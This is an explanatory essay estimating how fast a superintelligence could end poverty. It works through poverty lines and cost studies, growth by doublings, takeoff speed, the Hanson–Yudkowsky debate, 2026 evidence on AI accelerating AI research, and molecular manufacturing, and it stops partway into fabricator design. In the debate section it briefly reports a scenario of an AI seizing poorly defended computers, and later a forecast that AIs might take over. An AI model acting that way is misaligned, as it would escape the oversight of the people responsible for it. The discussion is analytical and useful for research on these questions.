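# How fast a superintelligence could end poverty

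## What ending poverty would mean and how much output it would take

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every kind of thinking, including science and engineering. Nobody has built one. Some people who expect one think it could end poverty within days or weeks of starting work, while others think it would take years or decades.

An AI cannot produce food by thinking alone, so all of these forecasts also assume some means of production. The more exotic one is molecular manufacturing, a proposed method in which machines build objects by placing molecules in exact positions, whereas today's industry cuts, melts and mixes material in bulk. Its basic unit would be the fabricator, a machine less than a thousandth of a millimetre across that builds parts by guided chemical reactions. A nanofactory, about the size of a desk or smaller, would join the output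 of very many fabricators into products large enough to use. Fabricators and nanofactories exist only as proposals.

Automated labour is software and robots doing the work people now do for pay, whether in an office, a mine or a field, and it requires no new chemistry. If automated factories built more automated factories, physical production would grow at an accelerating rate, which writers on the subject call an industrial explosion.

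### Where the clock starts

Four stretches of time lie between today's AI and a world without poverty.

- The AI's own advance is the time until a superintelligence exists. In a hard takeoff, the rise from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence takes minutes, days or weeks. In a soft takeoff it takes years or decades, and the economy changes along the way.
- Development time runs from having a superintelligence to having the first working machine of a new kind, such as a fabricator.
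- Build-up time runs from that first machine to enough machines to matter for world output.
- Delivery time runs from sufficient output to the point where poor people actually have the income, goods and services.

Estimates differ partly because people start counting at different points. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the AI's advance takes ten years, development two years, build-up six months and delivery three years. Someone who accepts all these numbers will report six months if they count from the first nanofactory to a world full of them, but fifteen and a half years if they count from today until a farmer in Malawi notices a difference. Eliezer Yudkowsky's scenario of "a few days", for example, starts with a superintelligence already running, so it cannot be compared directly with a forecast that starts today.

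Adding the four times together also assumes that each stage begins only when the previous one ends. In a soft takeoff they would overlap, since robots would be multiplying while the AI was still improving. Delivery might be able to begin immediately if the world already produces enough. Whether it does depends on what "ending poverty" means.

### The poverty lines and how many people live under them

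The World Bank counts anyone who lives on less than $3.00 a day as extremely poor. This line is in international dollars at 2021 prices. Our World in Data (2026) explains that one international dollar buys as much in any country as a US dollar bought in the United States in 2021. Three ordinary US dollars exchanged for rupees or kwacha would buy considerably more than three international dollars.

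In most poor countries, the surveys used to count the extremely poor measure what households consume, including the market value of food that a family grows and eats itself. So the figure of 811 million extremely poor people, given below, is not the result of overlooking subsistence farming. Mahler (2026), in the World Bank history of poverty since 1950 *Past, Present, and Future*, associates life under the poverty line with failing to meet basic needs such as food and shelter, and calls the line an austere definition.

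The World Bank introduced the poverty line in 1990 at $1 a day, as the cost of basic needs in a low-income country, according to its *Further strengthening how we measure global poverty*. The line stood at $2.15 in 2017 prices until June 2025, when the bank raised it to $3.00 in 2021 prices. Studies from before and after that change therefore count different people as poor.

The World Bank also has a higher poverty line of $8.30 a day for upper-middle-income countries and a "prosperity standard" of $28 a day. *Combining Income Growth with Inequality Reduction Benefits Everyone* (Lønborg and Yonzan, 2026) describes the $28 standard as roughly the average income in an economy just reaching high-income status. Some researchers want the poverty line itself set near that level. An article on the development-research blog GlobalDev argues that any extra income still matters a lot to people at the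 bank's top poverty line, then $6.85 a day, and uses an upper line of $21.50.

Poverty has fallen sharply since 1950 by the lowest of these measures. Mahler estimates that around 60% of humanity lived in extreme poverty then and about 10% does now, though he warns that the figures for the early decades rest on thin survey data. The World Bank's *Poverty* overview gives around 2.3 billion people in 1990 and 811 million in 2026, and it attributes the fall largely to growth in East and South Asia. The United Nations' *No poverty* (2026) gives a slightly higher 2026 figure of 826 million. Far more people fall below the higher lines. The World Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026) finds that some 3.7 billion people, nearly half of humanity, live on less than $8.30 a day.

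China is the fastest large-scale case of poverty reduction. By the World Bank's usual figure, the number of people there living on less than $1.90 a day, the Bank's older poverty line, fell by close to 800 million in about forty years from the late 1970s, an average of about 20 million a year. Mahler adds that China alone does not account for the global decline, and he names South Korea as another country that went from mass poverty to almost none. A superintelligence that ended extreme poverty in a single year would be reducing it about forty times as fast as China did on average.

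The decline in poverty has nearly stopped since about 2015. The United Nations finds that the global rate has dropped only three percentage points in that time, and the World Bank finds no change since 2019. The bank calculates that 243 million fewer people would be poor today if the pace of 2000–13 had continued. It projects that, at the growth rates of the past decade, both the share and the number of extremely poor people will be higher in 2030 than they are now. The United Nations is slightly more optimistic and expects a rate of about 9% in 2030, not counting the effects of the recent crisis in the Middle East. Neither expects the rate to change much.

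Mahler extends each country's current path to 2050 and gets a global poverty rate of about 15%, or more than 600 million additional poor people. Much of this is due to faster population growth in poorer countries. Population grows at nearly 2.5% a year in countries where more than a tenth of people are extremely poor, and at 0.5% elsewhere, so the world total can rise even while every country's own rate falls. Most of the countries that could reduce poverty quickly have already done so. Mahler counts 43 countries that are not on course to bring extreme poverty down to 10% by 2050, and all but ten of them suffer from conflict, poor economic management or high corruption. More machines would not obviously fix any of these problems, and a forecast of output alone leaves them out.

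Money is also an incomplete measure of poverty. The UN Development Programme keeps a separate index of people who lack things such as adequate housing, sanitation, electricity, cooking fuel or schooling. *Global poverty index rises for first time since its 2010 creation* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the index now counts 1.2 billion people in "acute" poverty. The rise is weak evidence that poverty is getting worse, because only 13 of the 108 countries covered had new data and population growth explains much of the increase. But these deprivations affect how quickly poverty could end, since cash can arrive in an afternoon while a sewer takes longer to build.

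### What it would cost to reach the lowest line

A simple way to estimate the cost of ending extreme poverty is to add up how far each poor person falls below the poverty line. Someone who lives on $1.50 a day when the line is $2.15 needs another 65 cents a day. The sum of these shortfalls, called the poverty gap, was 0.08% of world GDP in 2023 at the $2.15 line, according to *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (Sahoo, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2025), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper. The paper's main argument is that nobody could actually end extreme poverty for that amount.

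The trouble is that consumption is unknown for almost every household, because the surveys behind poverty statistics reach only 0.001% to 0.01% of a country's people. Asking everyone would cost too much, and people would have reason to understate their consumption if a payment depended on it. Existing programmes therefore rely on things an official can check, such as housing materials, household size and location, and use a small survey to estimate how these relate to consumption. Economists call this a proxy means test.

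Sahoo and colleagues look for the cheapest payment scheme that works within these limits. Their scheme can use information about household members, education, assets, livelihoods, location and the character of the community, because real programmes have used the same or similar information. It leaves out income because it is too hard to verify, and ethnicity because it is too controversial.

Let Y be a household's consumption per person, X its observable features, c the poverty line and t(X) the payment to a household with those features. The best scheme is the function t that minimises the average remaining shortfall, E[max(c − Y − t(X), 0)], while keeping the average payment, E[t(X)], within a budget. An extra dollar sent to households with given features reduces the shortfall only for those still poor, so it reduces the shortfall most where the share still poor is highest. The best scheme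 therefore keeps raising payments to whichever observable group has the highest remaining poverty rate, until those rates level out.

For fairness, the paper aims to shrink the total shortfall and not simply the number of poor people. The cheapest way to reduce the number of poor people is to pay those just below the poverty line and skip the very poorest.

Ending poverty costs more when officials cannot tell who is poor. Suppose a hundred people have households that look identical to an official, but their consumption is spread evenly between $1 and $4 a day. About 38 of them fall below $2.15, and their shortfalls add up to about $22 a day. To leave no more than one person poor, the official has to send all hundred about $1.12 a day each. That comes to $112 a day, about five times the total shortfall.

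The real ratio turned out to be similar. Using surveys from 23 countries that hold half of the world's extremely poor people, Sahoo and colleagues estimate that $170 billion a year would cut the poverty rate to 1% in each country, from 12% across all of them combined. That is 5.5 times the amount by which it would shrink the poverty gap. It is also 19% of the cost of a universal basic income at the poverty line, which Levitt (2026), in *What a Moonshot to End Extreme Poverty Would Cost*, puts at $895 billion a year. If each household must receive either nothing or one standard sum, the cost rises to $243 billion a year. The estimate comes to $318 billion a year, about 0.3% of world GDP, when extended to the rest of the world.

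The September 2026 revision of *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* covers 34 countries with 76% of the world's poor. It estimates a cost of $211 billion a year for those countries, which is 4.0 times the gap and, as before, 19% of the cost of a universal income. The global estimate falls slightly to $304 billion, or 0.28% of world GDP. Adding eleven countries to the sample barely changed the estimate, which makes it more credible.

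Both versions use $2.15 as their main poverty line, which is no longer the official one. The revised paper finds that using $3.00 raises the cost in the 34 countries by 64%, to $347 billion. It gives no worldwide figure for $3.00, but if the same increase applied everywhere, the total would be about $500 billion a year, a little under half a percent of world GDP. This total is a rough extrapolation, but it would have to be very far off to change the conclusion.

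The true cost may be higher. The surveys tend to miss refugees and displaced people, and paying all of them the full $2.15 would raise the total from 0.28% to 0.32% of world GDP, according to the revised paper. The calculation also holds prices and exchange rates fixed, but transfers several times the size of present aid could push up the value of poor countries' currencies. On the other hand, people who receive cash often invest part of it and earn more later, which would lower the cost. The cost recurs every year until recipients' other income rises.

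The cost also depends on the 1% target, which would leave about 80 million people poor. Each further reduction costs much more as the rate approaches zero, because the last poor households are scattered among many that look just like them. Reaching everyone would take something close to a universal income, so a forecast of ending poverty with no tolerance implies a cost several times higher than the figures above. A superintelligence might bring the cost down toward the bare poverty gap by better identifying who is poor. In the study's only test of this, in Togo, adding satellite images to survey data cut the cost by 6%.

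### Whether the world produces too little

The world already produces enough to end extreme poverty at today's line. World GDP was about $107 trillion in 2023, or $36 a day for each of roughly 8.1 billion people, which is twelve times the extreme poverty line. This comparison understates the margin because it uses market exchange rates, and a dollar buys more in poor countries. It also overstates the margin because GDP includes investment and public services as well as household consumption. Neither correction is close to a factor of twelve. The revised *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* puts world spending on alcoholic drinks at about eight times the cost of its scheme. Politics and ownership, much more than production, explain why nobody spends the 0.3% today.

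But the scheme would cost the 34 countries in that paper an average of 16% of their own GDP, which few governments of poor countries could raise. *Shortfall of domestic resources to eradicate extreme poverty by 2030* (2024), a World Inequality Lab paper, cites an estimate that a basic income at the national poverty line would cost low-income countries 79% of GDP on average. Poor countries produce too little to end their own poverty quickly without goods or money from abroad.

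The first three stretches of time, up to the point where machines have multiplied, are therefore not strictly necessary for ending extreme poverty. A very capable AI could in principle end it without any new machines if it controlled half a percent of world output and had a way to pay people. Even a thousandfold rise in output would not reduce extreme poverty if none of the gain reached the people living in it.

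Growth can still end poverty, but slowly and wastefully, because most of the new income goes to people who are not poor. The World Inequality Lab paper cites a 2015 estimate by Woodward that growth alone would take more than a century to end extreme poverty if each country kept growing at its present rate. The World Bank's 2026 report finds that faster growth of about 4% a year per person, twice the pace of the past 25 years, would bring the extreme poverty rate to 3% by 2050, according to the Vietnamese news site Báo Mới in *Thế giới có 1/10 số người sống với mức thu nhập dưới* (2026).

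Output starts to matter at the higher poverty lines. Bringing 3.7 billion people above $8.30 a day would take more than 0.3% of world GDP, and $28 a day is not far below the $36 each person would get if world GDP were divided equally. Redistribution alone might just get everyone to $28, because the equal share is larger at purchasing-power prices, but it would take most of the income of everyone in the rich countries and leave little for investment. Realistically, getting everyone to $28 requires a much larger world economy, so this is the goal for which fast-multiplying machines would make the most difference.

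### Counting in doublings

Things that grow by making more of themselves, whether they are economies or factories, grow in doublings. The formula is

N = N₀ × 2^(t/T)

where N₀ is the amount at the start, N the amount after a time t, and T the doubling time, the time in which the stock or the output doubles. If T is one year, a hundred machines become two hundred after a year and eight hundred after three. Turned around, the formula gives the time needed to reach a target:

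t = T × log₂(N/N₀)

The logarithm is the number of doublings. It grows very slowly, which is why forecasts with short doubling times sound so extravagant. Thirty doublings turn one machine into about a billion, which takes thirty years if each doubling takes a year, or a month if each takes a day. Nearly all of the disagreement about build-up time is therefore about the doubling time, T, and how long it can stay constant before a bottleneck (an input or task that nobody can speed up) makes it longer.

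An economy that grows at a steady annual rate g doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years. That is 35 years at 2% growth and 3.8 years at 20%.

The World Bank's Prosperity Gap provides a target for growth. Each person's gap is $28 divided by their daily income, so someone on $14 a day has a gap of 2 and someone on $7 has a gap of 4. The global average is 4.5 in 2026, so Lønborg and Yonzan write that incomes must rise nearly five times, on average, for everyone to reach $28 a day. A fivefold rise takes 81 years at 2% annual growth, about 9 years at 20%, and 2.3 years if output doubles every year.

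The fivefold figure is an average of each person's own factor, not the factor by which world output has to grow. Raising all incomes by the average factor would give some people more than they need and leave the poorest short. For the two people on $14 and $7, the average factor is 3, and tripling their incomes would give them $42 and $21, so the poorer one would still be below $28. If the new income went only where it was needed, their combined income would have to rise from $21 to $56, a factor of about 2.7.

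The table below gives the times for several starting points, on the assumption that the incomes in question grow at the stated rate throughout.

| Rise in income | Doublings | At 2% a year | At 20% a year | Doubling every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 times (from $8.30 to $28 a day) | 1.8 | 61 years | 6.7 years | 1.8 years |
| 5 times (global Prosperity Gap, rounded up) | 2.3 | 81 years | 8.8 years | 2.3 years |
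| 9.3 times (from $3.00 to $28 a day) | 3.2 | 113 years | 12 years | 3.2 years |
| 11 times (Prosperity Gap of Sub-Saharan Africa) | 3.5 | 121 years | 13 years | 3.5 years |

The figures vary far more across the columns than down each one, where the differences are modest. Someone at the extreme poverty line has much further to go than the average person, but needs less than one extra doubling.

Past changes in the Prosperity Gap give some idea of which column is ordinary. In East Asia and the Pacific, the gap fell from close to 21 in 1981 to 2.5 in 2026. That is a factor of 8.4, or one halving about every fifteen years, and some of it came from falling inequality. At that pace the world would close a fivefold gap in about 34 years. But the global gap has narrowed far more slowly in recent years, by barely 1% a year since 2013, according to the World Bank. At 1% a year, it would take about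 a century and a half to bring the average down to 1.

A growth rate of 20% a year for the whole world is therefore well outside experience. The World Bank forecasts total world growth of 2.6% in 2026, according to Daily FT's *World Bank* report, and some of that only keeps up with population. Doubling output every year would be even further outside experience, and reaching the $28 standard would still take longer than days or weeks. For output to rise fivefold in a week, it would have to double every three days from its present level, including food, housing and everything else that people at $28 a day consume.

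## How quickly AI itself would advance: hard and soft takeoff

Forecasts that poverty could end in days or weeks usually assume that a superintelligence has appeared suddenly. The argument for this is that AI can help to build better AI. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It could design a better successor, which could do the same. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow (recounted in Salvaggio, 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*).

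A milder version of this loop already exists. The capability of an AI model depends largely on training compute, the amount of calculation used to train it, and on algorithmic efficiency, the capability developers get from each unit of that calculation. Researchers raise algorithmic efficiency by thinking of changes, programming them and running experiments to see which ones help. AI can take over some of this work. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says in *When AI builds itself* that its employees wrote the code themselves until 2023. They then began copying short snippets from chatbots, and from 2025 they used agents, AI programs that can write and edit whole files on their own. Salvaggio reports that Anthropic claimed in May 2026 that Claude had written 80% of the code the company merged into its products and tools.

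Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that an explosion need not follow if each improvement is harder to find than the last, or if the research depends on some input that AI cannot supply.

### Optimisation power and recalcitrance

The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the matter into a simple relation in his book *Superintelligence* (2014):

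rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the AI. Recalcitrance is how much effort a given improvement requires. As long as people do the research, optimisation power grows only as fast as staff and budgets do. Once AI does most of it, every gain in the AI's ability adds to the optimisation power behind the next gain.

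Suppose an AI does all the research on itself, its optimisation power is proportional to its intelligence, and its first doubling of intelligence takes a year. The table shows how the later doublings depend on recalcitrance.

| Recalcitrance, each time intelligence doubles | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling | Ten doublings in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles | 1 year | 2 years | 4 years | 1,023 years |
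| Stays the same | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year | 10 years |
| Halves | 1 year | 6 months | 3 months | just under 2 years |

All three AIs look identical for the first year. In the last row, infinitely many doublings would fit into two years. No physical system could achieve that, so recalcitrance would have to stop falling at some point, which the formula does not specify.

Cunningham and colleagues express the same condition as an elasticity, the percentage by which the pace of discovery rises when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%. Progress accelerates by itself if the elasticity is above 1, stays exponential if it is 1, and slows if it is below 1. In industries from farming to semiconductors, the elasticity has been well below 1, and steady progress has required more and more researchers. AI research might differ because the AI systems it produces can do research themselves.

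*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) derives a similar threshold, a "reproduction number" that compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress becomes harder. An AI developer could pass this threshold before any acceleration was visible. Progress could also be rapid far below the threshold, for example because the developer bought more computers. So the speed of progress at any moment is poor evidence about which row of the table applies.

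There are good reasons to expect recalcitrance to rise at least some of the time. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples and clears the low branches first. Some parts of an AI system also have little room for improvement. If a piece of software already uses half of a chip's capacity, it can become at most twice as fast. And if training a model takes two steps of 50 days each, and AI can speed up only one of them, training will still take at least 50 days. Cunningham and colleagues expect such imbalances to produce "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates and then stalls at whatever AI cannot yet improve.

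Bostrom distinguished three speeds for the rise from human-level AI to superintelligence. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. Here, a hard takeoff means roughly his fast case plus takeoffs lasting weeks, and a soft takeoff covers most of his slow case and the longer part of his moderate one. A takeoff of several months falls between the two, which is awkward because some of the forecasts from late 2026 are in that range.

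### The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about takeoff in a long series of blog posts, which Yudkowsky's institute later published as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is their word for an AI that very quickly improves its own abilities. Both expected intelligent machines to change the world faster than anything before them. But Yudkowsky thought a single project or AI could improve itself until it outmatched everyone else, while Hanson expected the gains to spread through the whole economy.

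Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool. It makes tools that help to make better tools, keeps the improvements to itself, and emerges only when its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. He asked what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed building a set of computer tools that would improve one another. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed without coming to dominate any industry. Hanson argued that a good tool needs a few key insights and thousands of small ones, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He saw no reason why a small team of AIs would be an exception.

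Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop was too weak. He cared about "recursivity", the speed at which the output of a process becomes an input to it. A better mouse doesn't improve the engineer's brain, which does most of the engineering, whereas an AI that rewrites itself improves its own ability to do the rewriting. Hanson replied that he did not see why AIs would build up more of an advantage this way than human teams with tools do.

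Hanson and Yudkowsky came closer to agreement on what would let one competitor pull far ahead. Hanson's list included early wins that make later wins easier and designs that depend on a few crucial choices. It also included factors that would keep competitors close together, such as leaked information, shared standards and firms' need for one another's products. Yudkowsky accepted the list and added recursive self-improvement and the possibility that an AI could seize poorly defended computers and then defend them against other AIs. They still disagreed about how large each effect would be.

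They also used different historical comparisons. Hanson noted that the spread of farming and industry produced much less inequality between competitors than the origin of life did, when one form apparently wiped out all others, and he credited this mainly to information leaking more easily. Yudkowsky thought farming set too low a standard and preferred the arrival of the human brain, after which one species dominated the rest. Neither analogy settles much. AI companies can hire their rivals' staff, whereas a human brain could not copy its rivals' designs, but companies can also choose to leak less. When outside researchers examined Anthropic's progress in 2026, the company removed details that might have helped other developers speed up.

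Another disagreement, over manufacturing, bears directly on poverty. Yudkowsky's scenario of sudden dominance depended partly on molecular manufacturing. In the post "Whither Manufacturing?", Hanson questioned the common image of mature nanotechnology as a fridge-sized home appliance that makes anything cheaply from a few cartridges. He argued that no general law pushes production into the home. Large plants are often cheaper because the capacity of equipment grows with its volume, while its cost grows roughly with its surface area. Small local plants save on transport and can offer more variety. A superintelligence that invented a nanofactory might therefore still find it cheaper to build large plants and ship the goods.

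In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, from the same year, Hanson added that even radical nanotechnology would only lower the cost of capital for manufacturing, which made up less than 10% of US GDP. This is a useful corrective, but it assumes that nanotechnology stays within manufacturing. Machines that could also produce houses, solar panels and food would lower prices in several sectors at once, and poor households spend a much larger share of their budgets in those sectors than rich ones do.

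### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson predicted fast growth. His article divides economic history into eras, each with its own steady doubling time. During roughly two million years of hunting and gathering, the human population grew from about 10,000 to about 4 million, doubling every quarter of a million years. Population stands in for output here because there is no better data. The population of farming communities then doubled about every 900 years. After the Industrial Revolution, world output doubled about every 15 years.

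Growth therefore became about 250 times faster at the first transition and 60 times faster at the second. If a third transition followed the same pattern, Hanson wrote, the world economy would soon take between a week and a month to double. His round numbers give a slower range, from about three weeks (15 years divided by 250) to three months (15 years divided by 60). The $28 standard requires incomes to rise roughly fivefold on average, which would take about seven weeks at the faster of these two rates and seven months at the slower.

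If the transition were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, the economy would start doubling annually within three years of a noticeable break from the old trend, and could grow a millionfold in the two years after that. Hanson also counted nine doublings of the economy in the foraging era, seven in the farming era and ten so far in the industrial era. He inferred that another transition might already be overdue, or might come by around 2075 if the growth of animal brains is a better guide.

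This pattern rests on only two transitions. Their ratios, 60 and 250, give almost no indication of how widely such ratios vary. A third could easily be 5, or there might never be a third transition. Hanson suggested two even earlier transitions but called the evidence for them very speculative. He also conceded that it would be foolish to expect all patterns to continue, though he thought it equally foolish to ignore them. The growth modes are a reason not to rule out a doubling time of weeks, but they are far too little evidence to forecast one.

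Hanson's economic argument is more persuasive than the extrapolation. About two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages, so a machine that could replace human workers would affect far more of the economy than a better factory would. It takes decades to raise and educate a worker but very little time to copy a program, and computing costs have fallen much faster than the economy has grown. Hanson was writing about computer simulations of scanned human brains, but the argument applies to any software that does most human mental work. It also implies that growth could accelerate without superintelligence, because machines as capable as people would be enough.

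### Measuring takeoff by world output

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test that doesn't require measuring intelligence. A takeoff is slow if world output completes a doubling over a four-year period before it first doubles within one year. These doublings correspond to annual growth of about 19% and 100%. Christiano expected a slow takeoff because he thought AI somewhat worse than the first transformative systems would probably already be very useful, and people would put it to work.

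Even a "slow" takeoff, by Christiano's test, would bring the fastest growth in history, and one-year doublings of output might follow soon afterwards. At the 2.6% growth that the World Bank forecasts for 2026, output takes 27 years to double. The test rules out a world whose economy looks almost normal until an AI somewhere suddenly transforms it.

Tom Davidson turned this kind of reasoning into a quantitative model in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He measured takeoff as the time between AI that could perform 20% of the mental tasks in the economy, weighted by their economic value, and AI that could perform all of them. He expressed the gap between the two in effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If the more capable AI needs 10,000 times as much effective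 compute, closing the gap takes four years when effective compute grows tenfold a year and two years when it grows a hundredfold a year.

In Davidson's model, the growth rate rises because AI that performs more tasks attracts more investment and takes over more of the research on chips and algorithms. His median estimate for the whole takeoff was about three years, which is soft by the definition used here but leaves governments very little time. The result depends heavily on the size of the gap, which nobody can measure in advance.

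### The evidence from 2026

By 2026 researchers could look for the feedback loop in actual data. Cunningham and colleagues calculated whether it was strong enough to sustain an acceleration with no growth in human staff or computing power. The answer depends on the product of three quantities, which has to exceed 1:

- The first is the return to research, meaning how fast algorithms improve relative to the growth of research inputs. Algorithmic efficiency roughly triples each year, and so do the numbers of researchers and chips, which gives a ratio of 1.
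- The second is how far capability rises when algorithms improve. The authors use the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many AI tests, and get about 6.5 points for every 2.7-fold gain in efficiency.
- The third is how much more research gets done for each extra point on the index. Since 1/6.5 is about 0.15, the product exceeds 1 only if one more point yields at least 15% more research effort.

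Nobody has measured the third quantity directly, so the paper estimates it from reports by Anthropic's engineers. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, the benefit of AI to programmers was not clearly above zero. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in a later survey the engineers said that AI made them four times as productive. That is a gain of 9% a point, compounded over the 16 points. The paper concludes that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough to generate a self-sustaining acceleration", although they seem to be strengthening.

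The comparison of 9% with 15% looks more precise than it is. The fourfold figure is probably too high, as the authors acknowledge, and the 15% threshold assumes that research inputs still grow at their older rates. In a July 2026 note for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, two of the authors called the calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

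Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a different impression the same month as the paper, writing in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that he also urged developers to slow the improvement of their models. His statement and the paper's conclusion can both be true because "recursive self-improvement" has more than one meaning. According to METR's note, some people use the term for any feedback from AI to AI research, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for AI that improves itself with no human involvement.

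Anthropic's own published estimates were rising quickly by then. In its September system card (a technical and safety report) for Claude Opus 5.5, the company reported no sustained twofold speed-up and estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. About six weeks later, it told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that this definition requires progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, with AI as the plausible cause.

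The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR spent about eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. Anthropic's models have improved on the company's version of the capabilities index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup, and attributed most of it to AI. Human researchers still directed the work. Staff with access to the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what they had reported a few months earlier with a weaker model.

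Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, explains how a twelvefold gain in productivity could yield only a twofold gain in progress. Capability grows through better algorithms and more training compute. If only the algorithms speed up, they have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computers for experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of computers grows as before, labour has to speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. The easiest ideas also run out sooner, so she estimates that labour has to speed up roughly tenfold.

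The reported doubling in productivity is also relevant to the 15% threshold. At 15% a point, productivity doubles after five points, so if the newer model were less than five points better than the weaker one, the loop would have strengthened past the threshold. But this treats each worker's productivity as research effort, and Cotra's own calculation shows why the two differ. When research also needs experiments, doubling labour productivity does not double the research done. Such self-reports are also unreliable, because people find it hard to judge how long a task would have taken them without help.

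METR's conclusion about the cause is hard to weigh because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster, though he accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, and investors would probably welcome news of rapid progress. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, reports in his personal essay *Iron Makes Iron* that some sceptics attribute the growth to Anthropic's spending on computers, which is rising even faster than its models' capabilities. METR's finding about training compute only partly addresses their argument, because the money also buys computers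 for experiments and for running AI agents.

The measured doubling is probably real, at least for well-specified tasks at one company. But a single doubling of the rate is compatible with every row of the recalcitrance table, and with an acceleration that soon ends. Cotra notes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR saw no significant bottleneck to further acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues list several possible bottlenecks, including the possibility that better algorithms help only with more training compute, and political resistance, which helped to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

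Forecasters have nonetheless moved towards faster takeoffs. Christiano, who devised the test for a slow takeoff, said in November that very rapid progress could come very soon and that AIs might take over within 6 to 12 months, according to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time*. Mowshowitz gives somewhat less than even odds that an AI able to fully automate AI research will exist by the end of 2027, and he warns against treating that outcome as the baseline.

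### Why a fast takeoff need not end poverty fast

The day after a hard takeoff, the world would have the same farms, roads and factories as the day before. In the earlier invented example, cutting the AI's ten-year advance to a week reduces the total from fifteen and a half years to five and a half. A superintelligence would presumably shorten the later stages too, but that depends on how quickly it can run experiments, build machines and reach people, and a fast takeoff does not establish that it can do these things quickly.

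AI may also improve in ways that do little for the economy. Cunningham and colleagues separate the "narrow" abilities that help to improve algorithms from the "broad" ones that raise economic output. The feedback loop needs only the narrow ones, and is likely to be strongest where a computer can check the answer immediately, as in programming and mathematics. An AI could become superhuman at those while remaining mediocre at repairing a pump. So far the economic effects are small. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine out of ten of whom reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected AI to raise output by 0.8% over the next three. If AI research keeps accelerating while output barely moves, the world is unlikely to meet Christiano's test for a slow takeoff.

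A superintelligence would not have to wait for new factories to end extreme poverty, because the world already produces enough. It would still need permission to act, the right to use resources that other people own, and a way to deliver them to the poor. A sudden takeoff might make permission harder to get, because governments would have less time to agree.

A soft takeoff could raise poor people's incomes before a superintelligence exists. In Christiano's slow case, world output doubles over four years before the first one-year doubling begins. If everyone's income doubled too, everyone who started above $1.50 a day would end up above the $3.00 poverty line. AI progress in a soft takeoff also depends on the wider economy. AI companies need revenue or investment to pay for chips, so they have a reason to sell useful services widely, though mostly to customers who can pay.

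The result in that example depends mostly on the assumption that everyone's income doubles. Hanson expected the owners of machines, land and businesses to receive most of the gains from a robot economy, while wages might fall too low for most people to live on. In that case, even if the economy doubled every few weeks, someone whose only asset is their labour could be no better off.

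## How long the first molecular manufacturing machine would take

A superintelligence would need a working fabricator before it could use molecular manufacturing. Estimates of how long developing one would take range from a few days to decades, and some chemists think the machine cannot work as its supporters describe it. Automated labour has no comparable wait, because companies already sell robots.

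### How a fabricator would work

In ordinary chemistry, molecules drift in a liquid or gas until they happen to collide. A fabricator would hold a reactive molecule on the end of a tool and press it against a chosen spot, so that it bonds only there. Eric Drexler, the engineer who developed the idea in the 1980s, called such a machine an assembler.

*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes a design in which a computer-controlled arm presses a tool loaded with a few atoms against a workpiece until the atoms transfer. The arm then swaps the spent tool for a fresh one and repeats the process about a million times a second, while a conveyor belt carries workpieces from arm to arm. Thousands of these arms would fit in a cube a thousandth of a millimetre wide.

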